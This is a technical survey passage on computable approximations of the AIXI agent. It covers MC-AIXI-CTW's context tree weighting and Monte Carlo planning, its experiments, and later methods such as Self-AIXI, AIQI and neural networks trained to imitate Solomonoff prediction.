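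Earlier approximations of AIXI were mostly limited to tiny environments. Hutter notes that brute force is enough for repeated two-player, two-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In 2012 he rated MC-AIXI-CTW the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI yet, though its designers called their test problems modest even then.

MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the structure of AIXI's formula but replaces both of its computationally demanding parts. It uses context tree weighting (CTW) to average over a much smaller family of models than the set of all programs, which AIXI uses. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search (MC) to look ahead through a few hundred or a few thousand randomly sampled futures rather than every possible one.

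### Predicting a bit from the bits before it

Context tree weighting, published by Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens in 1995, is a method for predicting sequences of bits. Its models are prediction suffix trees, which are rules for how many recent bits to check before predicting the next one. For example, a tree might always check the last bit, and check the one before it only if the last bit was 0. This tree has three cases, or leaves: histories that end in 1, 10 and 00. Each leaf has its own probability for the next bit. A tree's depth is the largest number of bits it ever checks.

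The leaf probabilities come from counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator gives the next bit the probability

$$\Pr(1) = \frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}.$$

This is 1/2 with no data, 3/4 after a single 1, and 5/6 after two 1s. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no bit can rule a tree out.

Suppose the first bit is 0, which serves only as context, and the next four are 1010. With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, one that ignores the past and one that checks the previous bit. The table gives the probability each tree assigns to each bit as it arrives.

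| Bit | Previous bit | Tree that ignores the past | Tree that checks the previous bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| All four | | 3/128 | 9/64 |

The tree that checks the previous bit gave the data six times the probability that the other tree did. If both trees started with a weight of 1/2, the first tree's weight is now 6/7. It predicts a 1 next with probability 5/6, because a 1 has followed 0 both times. The other tree still gives a 1 a probability of 1/2. The weighted average of the two predictions is 11/14, or about 79%.

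This is Solomonoff's method with trees in place of programs, except that a tree that predicts badly loses weight gradually instead of dropping out.

### Averaging over every tree at once

Updating the trees one by one works only for very small depths. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. At depth 32, the smallest Veness and colleagues used in their experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Context tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them by updating 33 nodes per bit.

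It does this with a single large tree that has a node for every context up to the maximum depth D. Each node n stores how many zeros and ones have followed its context. From these counts comes KT_n, the probability that the KT estimator gives to all those bits together. The algorithm then computes a weighted probability for each node, starting at the bottom:

$$P_n = \begin{cases} \text{KT}_n & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D,\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KT}_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

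Here n0 and n1 are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The term with KT_n covers the trees that stop at n, and the product covers those that go further. Expanding the formula from bottom to top would give one term for every possible tree, so the value at the root is the average over all of them. In the example, the root's value is 1/2 × 3/128 + 1/2 × 9/64 = 21/256.

A new bit changes the counts only in the D + 1 nodes along one path from the root to a leaf. All other nodes keep their values, so they don't need to be recomputed.

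The halves in the formula also set the prior. A tree M starts with weight 2^(−Γ(M)), where Γ(M) is its number of nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 3, the tree that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2, the tree with leaves for 1, 10 and 00 has five nodes and a weight of 1/32, and the full tree that always checks three bits has a weight of 1/128. The weights of all the trees add up to 1. Trees with a larger Γ(M) start with less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

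### Turning percepts into bits

An agent has to predict observations and rewards given its own actions. Veness and colleagues write each action, observation and reward as a fixed number of bits and join them into one history. Later predictions use the action bits as context, but the estimators don't count them, because the agent doesn't need to predict actions it chooses itself.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a conference paper, uses a single tree for all the percept bits. A context of recent bits doesn't always show whether the next bit belongs to an observation or a reward, and mixing up the two can spoil the prediction. The longer paper uses a separate tree for each percept bit, so a 24-bit percept needs 24 trees. Between the two papers, the experience needed fell from 50,000 steps to 2,500 on a small maze problem, and from a million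 to 10,000 on a version of rock-paper-scissors. The comparison is rough because the conference paper lists the experience needed for optimal play, while the longer paper lists the experience needed for near-optimal play.

In the agent's formula, the average over all programs then becomes

$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\Gamma(M)}\, \Pr(\text{percepts} \mid M, \text{actions}),$$

where M now stands for a set of trees, one per percept bit, and Γ(M) adds up their costs.

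Veness and colleagues prove that these predictions converge if the true environment depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, in a way that doesn't change over time, and the trees are deep enough to cover those steps. The total squared error grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average error per step goes to zero, whereas Solomonoff's total error stays finite. The difference arises because each leaf's probability must be estimated from counts, and no finite amount of data determines it exactly.

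### Planning by sampling the future

The exact look-ahead in AIXI's formula takes time proportional to (number of actions × number of percepts)^horizon. In Cheese Maze, one of the test problems, the agent has 4 actions, a 9-bit percept (512 possible values) and a horizon of 8 steps, which gives (4 × 512)^8, or about 3 × 10^26, possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW came close to the best possible reward in this maze by simulating 500 of them before each action.

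Its search algorithm, ρUCT, extends a method called UCT that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and that had worked well in programs for the board game Go. It builds a tree of possible histories, starting from the present one. Each simulation goes through four stages:

1. The agent follows the tree from the present, choosing actions by a rule that balances tried and untried ones. The learned model supplies the percepts, drawn at random with the probabilities that it predicts.
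2. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it.
3. From there to the horizon the agent picks actions at random, and the model continues to supply percepts.
4. The algorithm adds the rewards from the simulation to the running average of each history along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward in the search. It can also stop the search early and choose an action from the averages so far.

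The rule for choosing actions inside the tree tries every action once and then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first part is the average reward from simulations that took action a at history h, rescaled by the remaining horizon m and the range of possible rewards from α to β. In the second part, T(h) counts the visits to h and T(ha) counts how often the search chose a there. This part is large for actions that the search has rarely tried.

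Suppose C is 1, and after 100 simulations L has a rescaled average of 0.6 from 90 tries and R has 0.5 from 10 tries. L scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and R scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next simulation tries R. Each try shrinks R's bonus, so the search returns to L if R keeps doing worse. Most simulations therefore go to the actions that look best, and the tree grows deepest there.

UCT assumes a fixed simulator, but an agent that is still learning changes its model as percepts arrive. ρUCT therefore updates the context trees after every imagined percept, as if it were real, and draws later percepts in the same simulation from the updated model. This lets it credit an action for the information it would bring, as AIXI's look-ahead does. After each simulation, the program restores the agent's actual beliefs by undoing the updates bit by bit in reverse order, which is faster than copying the trees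 each time.

With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values an exact search of the same model would find. With only a few hundred, they depend heavily on the random actions in the third stage. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues replaced these with actions that imitated the search's earlier choices, and the agent did clearly better in Cheese Maze.

The time a simulation takes depends on the depth of the trees, the horizon and the number of percept bits, but not on how many steps the agent has already taken, so the agent can run for millions of steps without slowing down.

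### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems, each of which it started without knowing the rules. During a learning phase, it took many random actions while building its model. At various points they turned off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps, so that earlier exploration would not lower the score. They ran the tests on a computer with two quad-core 2.53 GHz Intel Xeon processors and 24 gigabytes of memory.

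The table shows what the agent needed to get close to the best possible reward. Nobody knows the best possible reward for the ninth problem, a version of the arcade game Pacman.

| Problem | Task | Experience (steps) | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | Find the rewarded cell in a row of four that look the same | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese Maze | Find cheese, seeing only the walls around the current cell | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
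| Tiger | Work out by listening which of two doors hides a tiger, then open the other | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4×4 Grid | Reach one corner of a grid whose cells look the same | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s |
| TicTacToe | Play against an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
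| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | Play poker with three cards against a game-theoretically optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

These problems would be easy for a program that already had the rules, but learning them from scratch took a lot of experience. In TicTacToe, according to the conference paper, the agent's main difficulty was learning not to lose immediately by playing on an occupied square. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18 of a chip per round, or about 0.056, and the agent's measured average was 0.06. The conference paper calls this result the most impressive because the agent knew neither the rules nor the opponent's strategy. However, the agent needed five million steps to learn a game with two actions and six possible observations.

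The tiger problems needed the most search. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and 1 for listening, which locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. In the original version, the other door earns 10 points, so opening a door after listening once would lose 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree on where the tiger is, opening the other door gains about 6.7 on average. The agent has to plan several steps ahead to see that listening is worthwhile. In Extended Tiger, this took 12.6 seconds per action, or about 17.5 hours for an evaluation of 5,000 steps.

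### Rival methods

Veness and colleagues compared their agent with two others that also learn a model from their history. U-Tree, from Andrew McCallum's 1996 thesis, sorts histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test suggests that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ bases its predictions on Lempel-Ziv data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight problems.

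Active-LZ learned much more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW. In biased rock-paper-scissors, it was still below the optimum after 100 million steps, while MC-AIXI-CTW reached it within a million. Active-LZ also has to list every possible percept at each step, which was not feasible in TicTacToe because the board alone has 19,683 possible arrangements. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests were so slow that 50,000 steps took up to two days.

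The comparison has some weaknesses. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it for each problem. Their learning curves also plot reward against experience rather than computing time. On small problems both rivals need less computation per action, because they look up the best action in a table of estimated values instead of searching.

Veness and colleagues also tested the search algorithm on its own. They kept the learned model but replaced ρUCT with one-step rollouts, a simpler method that averages the results of many random futures after each possible first action, without building a tree. Both methods used the same number of simulations.

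| Problem | Average reward with ρUCT | Average reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese Maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Extended Tiger, the one-step method earned about as much reward as an agent that only listens. A plausible explanation is that standing up looks bad if every later action is random, because a standing agent that acts randomly soon opens the wrong door. Standing up is worthwhile only as part of a plan, which ρUCT can find.

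The simpler method did nearly as well on the other problems. Veness and colleagues attribute this to having chosen modest problems, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. The experiments are therefore better evidence for context tree weighting than for the tree search.

### Pacman

Pacman was meant to test how the agent copes with a much larger problem, one with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze, eating food pellets and avoiding four ghosts, which start to chase it when they come within five steps. It receives only a 16-bit observation, which covers the walls next to it, ghosts and food in its direct line of sight, whether it can smell food nearby, and whether a power pill is in effect.

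The agent learned not to run into walls, to look for food with its limited senses and to run away from ghosts. When the experiments ended, its average reward was still rising with both more experience and more simulations.

The agent did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues count as the main thing it missed. But they list no reward for catching a ghost, so chasing one may not have been worth much. The agent also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. This may be because its horizon in this game was only four steps, and with no food or danger in that range, one direction looks about as good as another.

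### What the program gave up

The largest loss is that MC-AIXI-CTW considers only environments in which the next percept depends on a limited number of recent bits, while AIXI considers every computable environment. For example, a very short program can print a sequence that alternates between 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, so a Solomonoff predictor would learn it quickly. But for most of a run of zeros, the last 96 bits are all zeros, so a tree that reaches back only 96 bits can't predict when the next change is due, no matter how much data it gets.

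The agent may still fail to learn an environment that a tree can represent if the tree has to be large, because each leaf needs its own data. A regularity that appears in a thousand contexts has to be learned a thousand times. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

AIXI can look ahead to the end of its life, however long that is, while MC-AIXI-CTW looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the problem. This limits exploration, because ρUCT counts the value of information only within the planning horizon. An agent that looks 5 steps ahead counts an experiment's immediate downside but misses a benefit that comes after 20 steps.

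Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions as well. At step t of the learning phase, it chose at random with probability εγ^t, with ε and γ picked separately for each problem. The chance of a random action halved about every 69 steps in the 1d maze but about every 690,000 steps in TicTacToe, so after half a million steps of TicTacToe the agent was still choosing at random about 61% of the time. This exploration ignores everything the agent has learned about which actions are informative or dangerous. It does no harm in a game that starts over after every loss, but it could be fatal in an environment with permanent traps.

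The theoretical guarantee also assumes that no mistake is permanent. Veness and colleagues prove that an agent of this general type earns close to the best possible average reward over a long enough life if the environment has a fixed, limited memory and every situation can recur. They admit the argument is not completely rigorous for their own program, because the theorem covers a countable set of models and the KT estimator allows uncountably many. The theorem also assumes that the agent always plans to the end of its life, which MC-AIXI-CTW never did.

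### What the program carries that the formula does not

AIXI's formula leaves open only the reference machine and the horizon, apart from the sets of possible actions and percepts. MC-AIXI-CTW has no reference machine, but someone has to decide how to write percepts as bits, how deep the trees should be, how far to look ahead, how many futures to simulate and how quickly to stop exploring. Veness and colleagues made most of these choices afresh for each problem:

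| Setting | 1d maze | TicTacToe | Kuhn poker | Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per step (action, observation, reward) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 + 18 + 3 | 1 + 4 + 3 | 2 + 16 + 8 |
| Depth of the trees, in bits | 32 | 64 | 42 | 96 |
| Steps of history within that depth | about 10 | about 2.5 | about 5 | under 4 |
| Horizon, in steps | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of a random action at the start | 90% | 99.99% | 99% | 99.99% |
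| Steps until that chance halves | about 69 | about 690,000 | about 6,900 | about 69,000 |

Several of these settings reflect knowledge of the problem. The agent had a horizon of 2 in Kuhn poker, where a round ends after one or two decisions, and a horizon of 9 in TicTacToe, where a game has at most nine moves. The encoding also affects how much memory the agent needs. In TicTacToe, the observation contains the whole board, so a memory of two or three steps is enough. If the agent had received only the opponent's latest move, it would have had to reconstruct the board from its history.

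In Pacman, the context trees cover less than four steps of history, so the agent can react to what it has just seen but can't remember which parts of the maze it has already cleared.

### Environments that nobody designed

In the nine problems, the designers knew what the agent would face. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a test that removes this advantage by having agents interact with randomly generated programs, and uses the results to estimate the Legg-Hutter score. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K. The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction for random numbers. The test stops any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps before producing a percept. Each program runs once with normal rewards and once with reversed ones, so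 that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

In episodes of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest, ahead of several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without building a model. It lost this lead in shorter episodes, and attempts to make it learn faster failed. More simulations per action consistently raised its score, while trees deeper than 8 bits made no clear difference in episodes of 50,000 steps.

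This is better evidence of generality than the nine problems, because nobody had chosen the environments to suit the agent. But the test used a single reference machine with small variations. The paper itself says that some machines would give misleading scores and describes its result as one data point in favour of simple machines.

### Cheaper ways to the same reward

Later agents earned similar rewards without the heavy planning. In *Context Tree Maximizing*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) kept only the best tree and replaced the search with Q-learning. Their agent found equally good policies on six problems, including Pacman, in about a tenth of the time. In *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) came close to MC-AIXI-CTW's reward on a large Pacman-like problem with less than half the computing time and 1/36 of the memory. Messias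 and Whiteson point out in *Dynamic-Depth Context Tree Weighting* that memory and noisy sensors are common difficulties for methods that learn from recent history with trees of this kind.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reran MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 Grid to compare it with their own agent, which predicts its future reward directly. Their agent did better on all three for the same computing time. To keep the running time manageable, they cut MC-AIXI-CTW's lifetime to 10,000 steps and, in the grid, its search to 40 simulations per action. The original agent had needed five million steps for Kuhn poker, and Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can still reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation.

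## Other ways to approximate AIXI: abstraction, self-prediction and neural networks

MC-AIXI-CTW looks for patterns only in the most recent bits of its history, and it has to simulate hundreds or thousands of futures before each action. Later methods change one or both of these features, and each leaves out a different part of AIXI.

### Checking statements instead of bits

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) keeps MC-AIXI-CTW's search and its averaging over trees, but each branch now checks whether a statement about the history, called a predicate, is true. A predicate can refer to any part of the history, however old.

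This removes the memory limit for any pattern that a predicate describes. For example, suppose the predicate is "the last 1,000 bits are all the same". A small tree can then quickly learn the sequence that alternates between 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones, because the next bit differs from the last one when the predicate is true and repeats it otherwise.

The truth values of the chosen predicates make up the agent's current state. The agent assumes that the next state and reward depend only on this state and its action. Any subset of the predicates could describe the state, and 30 predicates have about a billion subsets, so the agent discards the less useful predicates before it builds its trees.

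To choose among the predicates, the agent compares how often each reward occurs in different states. Suppose a reward occurs on 1 step in 100 overall, or at odds of 1 to 99. A state in which it occurs half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so that state helps to predict the reward. The agent marks every combination of state and action in which the odds exceed a threshold, and drops a predicate if removing it would leave all the marks unchanged. It repeats this for many random subsets of predicates and keeps the ones that survive often enough. Each reward has its own threshold, so predicates that matter only for rare rewards can survive. But the test uses only the immediate reward, so it could drop a predicate that matters for reaching a rewarding state later.

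Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's average over trees is a mixture of environments, which means that the usual convergence bound applies. For each model in the mixture, the total prediction error over n steps is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w} + D_n,$$

where w is the model's starting weight and D_n measures how far its predictions are from the true probabilities over those steps. If one model is exactly right, D_n is zero for that model and the error stays finite. If every model leaves out something important, D_n keeps growing and the bound guarantees little. What the agent can learn therefore depends on the predicates, and people have to set up the logical language that generates them. Yang-Zhao and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it lets designers build in what they already know about a problem.

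They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large networks of contacts between people, and called it the richest direct approximation of AIXI at the time. They also wrote that, twenty years after AIXI's publication, it was still an open question whether anyone could build a good practical approximation.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI evaluates an action by assuming that it will take the best action at every later step, and it must search to find those best actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own later actions instead.

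Self-AIXI uses a mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. In the one-line formula, the leftmost maximum remains, but each later maximum becomes an average over the actions the agent expects to take. The agent can estimate these averages from random samples instead of comparing the alternatives, as finding a maximum requires.

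The earlier example with actions L, R and S shows how much depends on the self-prediction. L is the right action under the 3-bit program and R under the two 5-bit programs, while S always earns 0.7. With two steps to go, the values of starting with L and with S are:

| What the agent expects to do on the second step | Start with L | Start with S |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best action, as AIXI assumes | 1.67 | 1.40 |
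| Choose at random | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Choose S | 1.37 | 1.40 |

An agent that expects to act at random sees no benefit in finding out which program is right, so it starts with S. If it plays many such games, each with a newly drawn program, it learns to predict that it will choose S. That prediction again makes S look best, and the agent never discovers that it would use the information from L well.

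Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and shares its maximal Legg-Hutter score. Kim and Lee, citing an earlier observation by Cole Wyeth, call the proof's assumptions unjustified. They make the agent act at random with a small probability at every step. In the example, the agent occasionally takes L at random and learns that it then picks the right action on the second step, so its estimate for L rises towards 1.67. They prove that this change eventually brings the agent's value within a small margin of the best achievable value, and that the margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn a correct model of the world.

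The new proof still requires the policy mixture to include the agent's own policy, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) meets it with a reflective oracle, the kind that reflective AIXI uses. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

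### Predicting returns instead of percepts

AIQI, which Kim and Lee published in February 2026, also has no environment model. For each available action, it predicts the return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, or, with a small probability, a random action.

A return becomes known only after H steps. If H is 4, the return from step 9 depends on the rewards from steps 9 to 12, so the agent can't learn from it until step 13. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in rotation. With four of them, the first handles steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, and by each of these steps the returns from all its earlier steps are known. AIQI also rounds every return down to one of M levels, so it has only M possible outcomes to predict.

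Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε above zero, suitable settings bring AIQI's value within ε of the best achievable value and keep it there, with probability 1. AIXI, like every agent that never acts at random, can't guarantee this for margins below 1/4. The required settings are demanding. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, they include returns over 917 steps, 10,000 levels, 1,307 predictors and a random action at most once in 10,000 steps. The theorem also doesn't limit how long AIQI may take to get this close.

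AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its predictors must allow for the true probabilities of its returns. Those probabilities depend on how the agent will act, and therefore on the predictors themselves. A reflective oracle again solves this problem in theory.

Unlike AIXI, AIQI can misjudge an action's value when it learns from another player's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a game like this three-step one. Choosing action 1 every time earns 1, starting with any other action earns 0.3, and starting with action 1 but then switching earns 0. Suppose the agent learns from the record of a careless player who, after starting with action 1, completes the sequence only 15% of the time. In that record, starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, so AIQI starts with a different action and earns 0.3. An agent that models the environment, as AIXI does, can work out the rules from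 the same record and earn 1.

AIQI beat MC-AIXI-CTW on three small games, using context trees as predictors. Its settings were far below those in the theorem, with returns calculated over 2 to 12 steps and divided into only 9 or 13 levels. But each of its eight runs per game lasted 100,000 steps, ten times as long as MC-AIXI-CTW's. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW also had only 200 simulations per action, instead of the 5,000 its designers had used.

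### Training neural networks on random programs

Solomonoff's method requires running every program on the reference machine. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues instead ran a large number of random programs to generate training data for neural networks, which they trained to predict the programs' outputs symbol by symbol.

The outputs of random programs follow Solomonoff's weights, since M(x) is the probability that a random program's output starts with x. When a network is trained on these outputs, its penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the next symbol. If 97% of the outputs that begin with a certain string continue with 0, the average penalty after that string is lowest when the network gives 0 a probability of 97%. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network would therefore make the same predictions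 as M without being given the programs themselves.

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote their programs in BrainPhoque, a variant of the language BF with seven instructions and 17 output symbols. Each program had 200 memory cells. Because the generator could not run programs forever, each one ran for at most 1,000 steps or until it had printed 256 symbols. Training a network took 64 million sequences.

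Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled some instructions with higher probability than others, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that, under mild conditions, such sampling still produces a universal mixture. The mixture is generally that of a different reference machine, so choosing how to sample the programs also means choosing the reference machine.

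They compared transformers with several recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. These included LSTMs, which are designed to remember for longer, and networks with an added stack or tape. They tested each type in three sizes, and larger networks generally predicted better.

The networks succeeded most clearly on sequences generated by random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. Neural networks can therefore learn to behave like an average over many models, at least when the class of models is small. The largest transformer was the best network on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

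Nobody can calculate the ideal score on the outputs of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used the length of the program behind each output, after removing redundant instructions, to get an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. Every network had a lower loss than this limit. But the limit is loose because it counts only one program for each output, while M counts all the programs that print it. The result therefore doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff prediction.

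Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols also did not perform as well on sequences of 1,024, where LSTMs did best. Transformers trained only on random programs gained only a little accuracy on the 15 algorithmic tasks. The networks' errors grew with the length of the program that generated a sequence, and the training data contained no patterns that take more than 1,000 steps to compute. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks are universal in the way Solomonoff prediction is.

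### Small average errors and large rare ones

A network may predict almost perfectly on average and still fail badly in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how badly. Suppose that a network's expected loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits higher than that of the ideal mixture. Averaged over all environments with their prior weights, its extra squared error is then at most a constant times η. But in a single environment μ, the limit on its total squared error is of the order of

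$$K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}.$$

The first term is Solomonoff's bound, and the second accounts for imperfect training. For η = 0.001 and an environment of 40 bits, the first term is 40 and the second is about a billion. Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in general, because for infinitely many environments, some predictor with an average loss this small has an error that large.

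The proof makes a good predictor worse where this barely affects its average loss. If the mixture produces a string with a probability of one in a million, replacing the 1,000 predictions after that string with coin flips adds at most 0.001 bits to the expected loss. But in an environment that always begins with that string, the predictor guesses blindly 1,000 times.

Extra training data for important but rare tasks can reduce the problem. If no environment's weight in use is more than C times its weight in training, the extra error is at most of order log C + Cη, and adding examples of a rare task lowers C.

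### Do language models approximate Solomonoff prediction?

Language models are trained with the same kind of penalty, but on human text instead of the outputs of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff prediction. They cite research in which this ability works like averaging over possible explanations, and evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. Human text also fits the tasks people care about better than the outputs of random programs do.

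*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that training of this kind doesn't amount to Solomonoff induction. The penalty is lowest when a model reproduces the probabilities in its training data, whatever they are. If the training text always continued "2, 4, 6" with 7, a perfectly trained model would predict 7, even if the shortest program that prints "2, 4, 6" printed 8 next. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, the preference for short programs came from the data generator. More computing power can bring a model closer to the probabilities in its data, but it doesn't add such a preference.

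Zenil and colleagues also consider good compression a weak test. In one of their experiments, context tree weighting compressed data much better than a transformer but was no better at recovering the rule that produced the data.

According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei defend a closer link between language models and Solomonoff prediction. A language model and a compressed code for a text can together form a program that prints the text. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code. If the code becomes 100 bits shorter, the program's weight in Solomonoff's sum, M, grows by a factor of 2^100. That weight is a lower limit on M, and it rises as prediction improves. This doesn't show that the limit is close to M, because other programs may contribute far more weight. Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that it is close.

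The two arguments are compatible. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a limited form of Solomonoff prediction, and deny only that the training objective guarantees it. No real network could match the ideal, since a 2018 study by Sterkenburg, which Young cites, found that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. Experiments are needed to determine how close existing models come.

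Zenil and colleagues report one such experiment, in which 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters had to predict digits produced by a class of 177,591 short programs. The test compares each model with the KT estimator, a simple rule that predicts from counts. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% never falls more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Over 256 symbols, others fell further and further behind, but the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the rule a weight between about 1 in 130 and 1 in 8,000.

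These results are evidence against typical language models behaving like a mixture that gives simple rules a reasonable weight. They don't rule out a universal mixture in general, because a universal prior can give any one rule a tiny weight. Also, 256 symbols are too few to show that a model would never level off. The models were also compressed to between 1.9 and 8.5 bits per parameter, which can make predictions worse.

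### Comparison with the leading AI systems

The table compares the four methods. Self-AIXI and AIQI are uncomputable in their ideal form, so their guarantees don't automatically apply to runnable programs.

| Method | Part of AIXI replaced | Guarantee kept | Largest test or main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical state abstraction | Sum over programs, by trees of predicates; full look-ahead, by sampling | Predictions converge if the predicates describe the environment well | Epidemic control on large contact networks |
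| Self-AIXI | Search for the best later actions, by self-prediction | With random exploration and a grain of truth, value ends up close to the best achievable | Proofs about the ideal agent |
| AIQI | Environment model and look-ahead, by predicted returns | With a grain of truth, value ends up within ε of the best achievable | Three small games, 100,000 steps per run |
| Neural imitation | Sum over programs, by a trained network; no planning | Predictions converge to those of a time-limited Solomonoff predictor, given unlimited data and perfect training | 6,000 test sequences per data source, up to 1,024 symbols long |

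The leading AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than any of these. Genewein and colleagues list some of their results, including a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These systems are built with large neural networks, vast amounts of data and reinforcement learning. None implements AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that AIXI's theory was the main reason for their progress.

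They do think the theory helps explain why the modern approach works. They argue that training a huge model to predict internet text approximates universal compression with limited resources, and that Self-AIXI and AIQI show a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

Modern systems also use their predictors differently from AIXI, which keeps its predictor and plans with it. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developers of language-model agents typically use the trained predictor only as a starting point for a policy, which they then adjust by reinforcement learning without using the predictor to look ahead. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far this training teaches models to plan implicitly, and say today's models are weak at robust planning.

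## How complex a computable general predictor must be

Every version of AIXI that can run either learns only some computable patterns or needs an impossible amount of computing time. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) asked whether researchers had yet to find the right way to turn the theory into a program, or whether something more fundamental prevented it. The most direct answer comes from theorems in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), which show that a computable predictor able to learn every bit sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Solomonoff prediction is exempt only because no program computes it.

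### What counts as learning

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and outputs a guess at the next bit. It must always answer, but it may use as much time, memory and data as it needs. A predictor *learns to predict* a sequence if every guess after some point is right, even if nobody can tell when that point has come. Legg considers only infinite computable sequences, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

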